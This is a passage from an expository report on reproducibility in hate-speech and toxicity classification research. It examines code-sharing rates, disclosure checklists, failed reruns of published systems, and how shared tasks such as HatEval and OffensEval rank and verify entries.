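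Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. In 45.9% of them, the authors claimed to link to their code. Two of the conferences also recorded reviewers' opinions on reproducibility. There, submissions that claimed to link to code scored 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale than those whose authors answered "no", the largest difference of any checklist item. But the reviewers were judging how easy a result looked to reproduce, and sharing code barely affected whether a paper was accepted.

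Arvan and colleagues counted links to code in published papers instead of relying on authors' answers. Of more than 1,300 papers at EMNLP 2021, 723 linked to a code repository.

| Papers | What the researchers counted | Share with code |
|---|---|---|
| ACL 2011 | Working links, among papers that used code | 18.6% |
| ACL 2016 | Working links, among papers that used code | 36.2% |
| Four conferences, 2020–2021 | Authors' claims at submission | 45.9% |
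| EMNLP 2021 | Links in published papers | About 55% |
| NAACL 2022 | Papers that received an optional code badge | 24.3% |

Sharing probably became more common over the decade, but the rows measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. The low figure for NAACL 2022, for example, leaves out authors who shared code without applying for the badge.

Authors may also overstate how often they share code. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure was 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked. Magnusson and colleagues apply the same ratio to their own data and estimate a true rate of 32.8%. They describe this as the rate for accepted papers, but it follows from the 45.9% claimed for all submissions. The 47.5% claimed for accepted papers would give an estimate of 33.9%.

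Answers given at submission can also understate how much code is eventually released. Authors who planned to publish their code after acceptance answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable", depending on how they read the question. Code links were also much more common in final papers than at submission, appearing in 74.4% of final papers at NeurIPS 2019.

Submissions without code often omit other information too. Among them, 19.6% also did not explain their evaluation metrics. A reader of such a paper on hate speech might not know which of the two formulas for macro F1 it used, and could not check the code to find out.

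### What happened when researchers ran the code

Wieling and colleagues chose ten papers for which they had obtained both code and data. A master's student reran the experiments on an ordinary laptop, with a limit of eight hours per paper. The student reproduced the published results exactly for only one paper. For five more, the results were within two percentage points of the published ones, after leaving out one missing value and some results from very small samples.

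Four of the five papers from 2016 passed this test, compared with two of the five from 2011. The fifth paper from 2016 was included only because its authors had asked, and one of its scores came out 3.7 points too low. Software versions also affected scores. A 2011 classifier with a published score of 94.98% reached 94.8% with the original version of a software library but only 83.3% with the newest one.

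Arvan and colleagues did worse with newer papers. They picked eight at random from the EMNLP 2021 papers with code and succeeded with two. The other six failed before producing a final score:

- Two repositories did not explain which program produced which result.
- One program crashed after about an hour.
- One depended on a file of pretrained word embeddings that was no longer online.
- One could train a model but not evaluate it, because the scoring software no longer installed.
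- One needed several GPUs and had a programming error. Its authors later sent a fix, which Arvan and colleagues had no time to test.

Trained weights or saved outputs would have helped in some of these cases. The missing embeddings were trained weights, and their loss stopped the whole experiment. For the paper whose evaluation software had broken, someone could have scored the original system's outputs with another program if those outputs had been available.

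The two studies' success rates can't be compared directly because Arvan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it produced any results, while Wieling and colleagues used a two-point limit on the difference from published scores. In one of Arvan and colleagues' two successes, scores for five models were between four and 27 points below the published ones. In the other, they trained the model for one pass through the data instead of 200, and its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. Neither would meet the two-point limit, so their success rate would fall from two in eight to none in eight. If the late fix worked, their looser standard would give three in eight.

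Neither sample is very informative about harmful-content classifiers in particular. Most of these classifiers are smaller and simpler than the systems in recent NLP papers, so they should be easier to run, but their data disappears more often.

### Artefact review and badges

Conferences in other branches of computer science, such as PLDI and OOPSLA in programming languages, have a stronger check. Authors of accepted papers can submit their code and data to a committee, which follows their instructions and judges whether the files produce the results in the paper. Successful papers get a badge on the first page. Arvan and colleagues want NLP conferences to adopt this system and to require complete artefacts instead of source code alone. They also suggest including a small experiment that runs quickly on ordinary hardware, as one of the two papers they managed to run had done.

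At NAACL 2022, authors could submit a link to their code and receive an Open Source Code badge, and the organisers checked that the code was available. The organisers also planned to verify models inside Docker containers, but had not published the details when Arvan and colleagues wrote. The badge gives readers a better guarantee than a ticked box, but it does not mean that anyone has run the code.

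Full artefact review takes reviewers time and requires authors to upload large files. But it would suit harmful-content research well, because a committee could test a classifier confidentially when the authors have good reason not to publish the weights or the posts. Magnusson and colleagues suggest something similar for code that companies cannot release, and propose letting authors submit code a week after the paper deadline.

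### Has the checklist improved reporting?

The first checklist may have had some effect. Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with a manual check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, two years before the checklist existed. Eight of ten items were more common in the later papers, but authors reported those figures themselves and may have exaggerated. The answers hardly changed across the four conferences of 2020 and 2021.

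In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the second checklist on how authors describe human annotation. Such descriptions matter for hate-speech classifiers because people with different backgrounds often label the same post differently. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 41 papers, the model agreed with the final human labels about as well as two human readers agreed with each other.

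Each task's score was the share of applicable details that the authors reported. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared the yearly averages from 2022 onwards with a continuation of the earlier trend. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Scores kept rising after 2022, but more slowly than before.

This is weak evidence against the checklist. The comparison uses eight yearly averages, and some papers published in 2022 were probably submitted before the rule took effect. The score also includes details the checklist doesn't cover, such as whether annotators received training and how the authors resolved disagreements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that NLP researchers may already have been adopting the practices that the checklist made official.

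Authors described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. They made the labelling guidelines available for 34.1%. Authors did not report more overall in papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, bias and humour, although annotators' backgrounds matter most there.

In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, the first set published under the new rule, and concluded that many authors treat the form as a formality. In the main programme, the checklists for 281 of 1,809 papers (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction, such as denying the use of any artefacts and then claiming to have documented them. The abstract gives this rate as 6%, which doesn't match the counts.

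Their other headline figures need more caution. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. They count only 223 "no" answers to the question about risks in the main programme, about 12% of papers, so most of the 53% apparently marked it "not applicable". The guidance itself expects many papers to be basic research with no particular application, so that answer may be reasonable for a paper on parsing sentences, but it is much harder to defend for one on detecting hate speech.

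They also judge 44.9% of the justifications for "no" answers inadequate because these were blank or had at most ten words. Length is a poor measure of quality, since one of their own examples of a proper explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has only eight words and would count as inadequate. Missing justifications are a clearer fault, and 17.1% of those who answered "no" on risks gave no reason.

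### Checklists from toxicity research

Researchers can complete a disclosure form correctly and still reveal little. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) completed the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their EMNLP 2025 paper on hate-speech detection across languages. They answered "yes" on licences, training settings and statistics, and said where in the paper to find each. They marked the question on risks "not applicable" and left the explanation blank. They did the same for the question about offensive content and identifiable people, although the guidance for that question mentions hate speech.

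None of this broke the rules, since "not applicable" needs no justification. It also doesn't show that the authors were indifferent to risk. Dementieva and Fraser also co-wrote the HIPPO paper, which warns that the model could be used for censorship. The form doesn't show whether Ghorbanpour and colleagues released their code or trained classifiers, because no question covers this.

Answers on risk vary between similar papers. Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025), who presented a classifier of "socially unacceptable discourse" at the same conference, also marked risks "not applicable". Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who presented a detector at ACL 2026 for hateful posts that combine text and images, answered "yes" and pointed to a section on ethics.

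NeurIPS has its own form, which does ask about open access to code and data. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) answered "no", explaining that they were keeping both private during anonymous review and planned to release them after acceptance. This reason is common and legitimate, but readers of the finished paper can't tell from this answer whether the code and data were ever released.

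They also answered "no" on error bars, explaining that they had used a random seed of 1 for all experiments. A single seed doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs. On one of their three benchmarks, their detector scored 20 points higher in average precision than OpenAI's GPT-4o, a lead that another seed would be unlikely to reverse. On another, with 1,000 test texts, it led by less than four points, and a few more runs would have shown whether that lead was stable.

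Even some of the "yes" answers on the checklist don't match the paper. According to the checklist, Appendix A lists the computing hardware as Nvidia V100 GPUs. But Appendix A discusses the work's effects on society, and Appendix C lists A100 GPUs. The checklist also marks dataset statistics as reported. The main text gives 15,063 validation and test examples, but the sizes listed for the individual datasets add up to 10,000. The GPU model probably makes little difference to the results, but someone reproducing the test scores would need to know what happened to the other 5,063 examples.

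### No count of released checkpoints

These audits counted code links, data links, annotation details and checklist answers, but not trained weights. There appears to be no published figure for the share of harmful-content papers that release their weights. Download numbers for individual models such as HateBERT can't be used to estimate this share, because they leave out classifiers that were never put online.

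Researchers could now count how many papers on hate speech and toxicity release working weights. They could select the relevant papers from a dataset published by Jinnath and Zhao, which links all 3,214 papers to their checklists. AI agents could then follow the links in each paper and try to run any weights they find. A paper should count only if its checkpoint loads with its tokenizer and settings and reproduces at least one published score, because counting links alone would repeat the main weakness of the code audits.

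## Shared tasks: what competitors and organisers report

A shared task can produce a hundred harmful-content classifiers in a few months. All the teams get the same data and metric, so their scores are easier to compare than those in separate papers. But a conference checklist can only cover teams that write a paper, and each task's organisers decide whether teams must write one.

EXIST (2026), a shared task on detecting sexism, followed a typical timetable. Teams received labelled training data on 26 February and unlabelled test data on 9 April, and had until 7 May to submit their predictions. The organisers compared these with labels they had withheld and announced the results on 28 May. Teams then had one week to submit a system description paper, a short paper explaining their entry. The organisers also write an overview paper with the ranking and a summary of the methods.

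Teams learn their scores before their papers are due, so a team that did badly has little reason to write one. Teams that do write a paper may not mention extra training data they used, or may describe a combination of models that nobody else can rebuild. Only the organisers can check the scores until they release the test labels.

### HatEval and OffensEval

Two of the largest shared tasks on harmful content ran at SemEval, a yearly workshop that hosts several such tasks, in 2019. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes HatEval, which covered hate speech against immigrants and women in English and Spanish tweets. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes OffensEval, which covered offensive English tweets.

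| | HatEval | OffensEval |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that submitted predictions | 74 | 115 |
| Teams that sent a paper | 38 (51%) | 50 (43%) |
| Entries in the main English task | 69 | 104 |
| Winner, macro F1 | 0.651 | 0.829 |
| Second place, macro F1 | 0.571 | 0.815 |
| Organisers' simple word-based classifier | 0.451 | 0.690 |
| Program that flags nothing | 0.367 | 0.420 |

About 800 teams signed up for OffensEval, and nearly 700 of them never submitted anything. Many probably only wanted the data, but some may have built a classifier and dropped out when it did badly. The follow-up task received 70 papers, a record for SemEval, according to *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020).

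Some of the best teams did not publish a paper. Panaetius came second in HatEval's main English task, well ahead of the third-placed team's score of 0.535, but never described its system, so readers cannot tell what it did differently.

Basile and colleagues still had Panaetius's predictions and used them to study errors. The three best English entries all gave the same wrong label to 569 tweets, 19% of the test set. Of these, 507 were harmless tweets wrongly flagged, about 29% of the harmless tweets in the test set. If organisers published every team's predictions, outsiders could do the same analysis for any entry, including those without a paper.

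### Simple winners and complicated ensembles

The two winning entries were simple. The OffensEval winner, NULI, split hashtags into words, replaced emojis with words, and fine-tuned a standard BERT model for two passes through the data with default settings. The HatEval winner, Fermi, used a public Google model to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on those lists. It used only the data the organisers provided.

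An outsider could probably rebuild either system from its description, but might not get the same rank. OffensEval's test set has only 860 tweets, so one percentage point of accuracy is about nine tweets, and the entries in second to sixth place were less than a point of macro F1 apart. Changing only the random seed moved the scores of Masud and colleagues' classifiers by more than that on the same tweets. Running NULI's checkpoint would confirm its score of 0.829, but a retrained copy could easily score a few points lower even if nothing was wrong with it.

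Other entries are much harder to rebuild. NLPR@SRPOL, one of the three best teams by average rank across OffensEval's three subtasks, used an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. The ensemble included an early GPT model, two other pretrained networks and a random forest (a large group of decision trees). The team trained its models on several public datasets and one of its own, which linguists had labelled. To retrain the system, an outsider would need that dataset, the settings of every model and the rule for combining their outputs. Five of the ten best teams in the second subtask also used ensembles.

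The winner of that subtask instead used a keyword filter to sort offensive tweets into targeted insults and general swearing, and scored 0.755. The same team had come 76th in the main task. Nobody can repeat the result without the keyword list, and Bose and colleagues had the same problem with swear words.

OffensEval allowed outside training data, and several teams reported using it. Organisers can't detect extra data from a file of predictions, so they rely on teams to report it honestly. The organisers of MultiPRIDE, a task on reclaimed language, distinguish "constrained" entries, which use only the supplied training data, from "unconstrained" ones. Teams must declare an unconstrained entry when they submit it and describe the extra data in their report. This makes scores easier to compare.

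### From 0.68 to 0.45

Fortuna and colleagues entered both tasks with their rebuilt version of an earlier hate-speech classifier. Before submitting, they tested it on labelled tweets they had not used for training, 1,000 for HatEval and 320 for OffensEval.

| Macro F1 | Cross-validation | Their own test | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| OffensEval | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

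They write that the HatEval score fell from 0.77 to 0.45, but their table gives 0.68 for HatEval, and 0.77 is the same system's score on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. The score therefore fell by 23 points, not 32, which is still far more than the six points lost in OffensEval.

The cause was probably not a mistake in their entry. They came 35th with a score of 0.450, which was the median for the English entries and almost the same as the score of the organisers' simple classifier, which beat about half of the entries. Their accuracy was only 48%, while flagging no tweets at all would have given 58%.

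Fortuna and colleagues suspected that the test tweets differed from the training tweets, although about 42% of each set were hateful. The figures in the overview paper support this suspicion. Among hateful English tweets about women, 65% in the training data and 81% in the test data targeted one person. Most of the training tweets about women came from two earlier competitions on misogyny, and the organisers collected the other tweets between July and September 2018.

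The errors shared by the three best entries also suggest a cause. One of the harmless tweets they flagged is a fond joke about the writer's mother that contains the word "bitch". The organisers had used that word as a search term, along with hashtags such as #buildthatwall. If such words usually marked hateful tweets in the training data but appeared in more harmless tweets in the test data, classifiers that relied on them would flag too many harmless tweets. Testing this on all the entries would require their predictions, and nobody appears to have done it.

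The hidden labels were useful here. Fortuna and colleagues had followed good practice by testing on tweets outside the training set, but those tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets, so the tests did not reveal the fall in scores. If labels stay hidden after a competition, however, outsiders cannot recompute a score or examine the errors. The organisers of both tasks later published their data. HatEval is available on Hugging Face under a non-commercial licence, so anyone who still has a 2019 checkpoint can run it on the test tweets and check its score.

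### Why HatEval's organisers withheld user identifiers

The published HatEval data has no information about who wrote each tweet, and Basile and colleagues replaced Twitter's identifiers with new numbers. When Arango and colleagues asked which tweets came from the same user, the organisers declined to say, citing users' privacy under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their main reason, however, was that they believed hate-speech detection should focus on language, not users.

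The privacy concern is serious because an identifier leads straight to an account, and the dataset labels some of the tweets as hate speech, which could harm the people who wrote them. An identifier could also lead to the people they attacked, since the organisers found some tweets by monitoring the accounts of potential victims. Removing identifiers gives only partial protection, because anyone can search for the text of a tweet that is still online.

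The second reason is weaker. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, two users were so prolific that a classifier could score well by learning how they write. Anyone who wants classifiers to learn about language should therefore check whether a few users dominate the data. This is a particular concern with HatEval, because another of its collection methods was to download the past tweets of "identified haters", which could easily have produced many tweets from a few people.

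Arango and colleagues suggest a compromise: disclosing at least whether a large share of the messages comes from the same users. A table of tweet counts per unnamed author would do this and identify almost nobody. The organisers could also make sure that no author appears in both the training and test data, and say so. A third option is to share author information privately for research, as Davidson did with Arango and colleagues for his dataset.

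### What organisers require

SemEval teams are "encouraged, but not required" to write a paper describing their system, according to SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Individual tasks can be stricter. The SemEval-2026 task on polarised posts includes only teams that write a paper in its final ranking (POLAR Shared Task, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). GermEval's 2019 task on offensive German posts had a similar rule, and its organisers could reject a paper for poor quality and so remove the team from the official results. GermEval still runs such tasks, including one in 2025 with three subtasks that earlier competitions had largely neglected (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, *Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection*, 2025).

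EXIST and PAN both belong to CLEF, a European forum for shared tasks. PAN is a group of tasks on authorship and the detection of AI-written text. CLEF's *Submission Instructions* for 2026 require participants to submit a paper, which CLEF calls working notes.

| Task or venue | Is a paper required? | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval in general | No | Since 2020, SemEval has asked organisers to archive their datasets |
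| POLAR Shared Task, 2026 | Yes, for the final ranking | Teams must cite extra datasets; test labels come out after the competition |
| GermEval, 2019 | Yes, for the official results | Teams also complete a survey |
| CLEF, 2026 | Yes | Organisers must write an overview |
| MultiPRIDE | Extra data must be described in a technical report | Teams must declare extra training data |

Teams don't always publish a paper, even when the written rules require one. In 2025, 114 teams sent predictions to EXIST, but only 33 working notes (29%) appeared. This is a lower share than at HatEval, although reviewers may have rejected some papers. Another CLEF document for 2026 only "requests" a report from each group, which may be closer to actual practice.

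Leaving teams that don't write a paper out of the ranking seems to work better. The POLAR task ended with final submissions from 67 teams and 73 system description papers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because teams that didn't write a paper may be missing from the 67. The organisers also point to the system description paper when they explain how they will verify a submitted model, but a description can't confirm the model's score.

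Organisers of competitions with prize money can also get working code by refusing to pay the winners until they hand it over. Jigsaw's toxic-comment competitions on Kaggle and Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge both offered prizes. Such a condition affects only the few teams that win, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the other entries did worse.

Ranking rules can also inflate scores. The organisers of MiSonGyny (2026), a task on misogyny, ranked each team by its best F1 score across all submissions and did not require teams to write a paper. Suppose a team submits ten equally good classifiers whose scores vary randomly, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 points above the classifiers' true level, while a team that submits once gets no such advantage. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many times each team submitted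 and what it scored each time.

### What participants want

*Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey of 167 people who knew what a shared task was, most of whom had taken part in one. Of the respondents, 64% saw a lack of replicability in some tasks. Because of a fault in the online form, only 89 people answered the next question, and 81 of them called the lack of replicability a problem.

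Almost everyone supported more disclosure. Only four people leaned against making system descriptions public, and only three against reporting exact details of extra data. In their own work, however, 70% tended to report positive rather than negative results. Some complained about teams that did very well and then published neither code nor a description. Others blamed the four-page limit that some tasks set for papers, which is too short to describe a complicated system.

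Respondents to Parra Escartín and colleagues' survey were volunteers from mailing lists and social media, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The researchers consider their results valid partly because they had more than five times the 30 responses a textbook recommends as a minimum, but a larger sample doesn't make these volunteers representative. The survey also predates the conferences' reproducibility checklists. The survey is good evidence of which problems participants had met, but weaker evidence of how common those problems are today.

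Based on the answers, they propose a checklist for organisers. It includes questions on whether organisers and annotators may compete, whether every team must write a paper, and whether teams must release their code, their data and a list of all the data they used, but none on releasing trained weights or saved predictions. It sets no minimum standard, so an organiser can answer "no" to every question about disclosure and still have used it correctly. Teams and readers would at least know in advance what to expect.

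Some of its suggestions also conflict with openness. To stop weak teams from withdrawing, organisers may let them remain anonymous or publish only the highest scores. Anonymity removes little information, since readers can learn from a poor result without knowing who produced it, but publishing only the highest scores removes much more. If HatEval had done this, readers would not have known that about half of the English entries failed to beat a simple word-based classifier.

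### Submitting software instead of predictions

Organisers can check much more if they receive the program itself. PAN's *Shared Tasks* (2026) asks teams to prepare their entries as Docker images and upload them to TIRA, a platform that runs them. Teams have made more than 1,100 submissions to PAN this way since 2012. Some PAN tasks accept only software and release the test data after the conference.

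If HatEval had taken submissions as software images, Panaetius would have uploaded one containing its trained classifier, tokenizer and settings. The platform would have run the image on test tweets that the team never saw and scored the output. Even without a paper from Panaetius, the organisers could later have run the same image on OffensEval's tweets, or changed a word in a tweet and compared the labels. They could also have confirmed the original score years later, even if the software libraries had changed or become unavailable.

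Teams that never receive the test texts also can't label them by hand or train on them by accident. The two errors that Arango and colleagues found in earlier classifiers therefore could not have inflated a score on such a test, unless copies of the test posts were also in the training data. The organisers also don't have to distribute abusive or private posts to a hundred teams.

An image still has limits as evidence. It may contain only the finished classifier, so nobody can see how the team trained it or on what data. A program that sends each text to a commercial language model stops working when the company withdraws that model. Unless the organisers publish the images, outsiders have to ask them to run every new test.

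PAN has applied its rules less strictly to toxic language. In its 2024 text detoxification task, in which systems rewrite toxic sentences politely, PAN let teams submit output files and offered TIRA only as an additional option (PAN, *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, 2024). In 2025, PAN directed teams to another competition site, CodaLab (PAN, *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025*, 2025).

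### When the paper and the code disagree

Other researchers rarely try to replicate a shared-task entry. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) tried to replicate a system from AuTexTification, a 2023 task on AI-written text in English and Spanish. The system judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text, partly from how predictable each word is. It does not look for harmful content, so the size of the differences they found may not carry over to hate speech, but the causes could affect any classifier.

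The original team's published code did not match its paper. According to the paper, the team used a random 20% of the training texts for validation, but the code used a ready-made split based on topic. This choice can change which version of a model scores best, because a split by topic tests the model on less familiar material than a random split does. The paper also gave a rule for when to stop training, but the code trained for 20 passes and saved predictions after each one.

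The code for some of the language features was missing, and two Spanish language models the system needed were no longer available by November 2025. Skurla and colleagues replaced the models with similar ones, ran the published code with small repairs, and also built their own version from the paper.

| Macro F1, telling human from AI text in English | Published | Published code, rerun | New version |
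|---|---|---|---|
| Main system | 0.740 | 0.603 | 0.810 |
| Main system with word-frequency and grammar features | 0.810 | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Word predictability alone | Not reported | 0.850 | 0.887 |

Skurla and colleagues describe differences of 0.008 to 0.070, but these are between the published scores and those of their new version. The published code did worse, falling short of the paper's scores in all eight comparisons across both languages, by up to 13.7 points. The missing Spanish models can't explain the English gaps. Chance may explain part of them, because the new version's scores on this English task had a standard deviation across three random seeds of 3.4 points for the main system and 7.7 points with the added features.

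The last row of the table, which may be the most useful result, shows that word predictability alone did better than the two larger systems that included it, in both the rerun and the new version. The original paper reported no comparable test score, so its readers could not have known that the extra parts seemed to make the system worse at this task.

A Docker image of the 2023 entry would contain the lost Spanish models, and running it on the test texts would show whether the published scores were right. It would not show which split the team used to choose its final model. Skurla and colleagues would need the exact version of the training code to determine that, and they acknowledge that the public repository may hold a different one.
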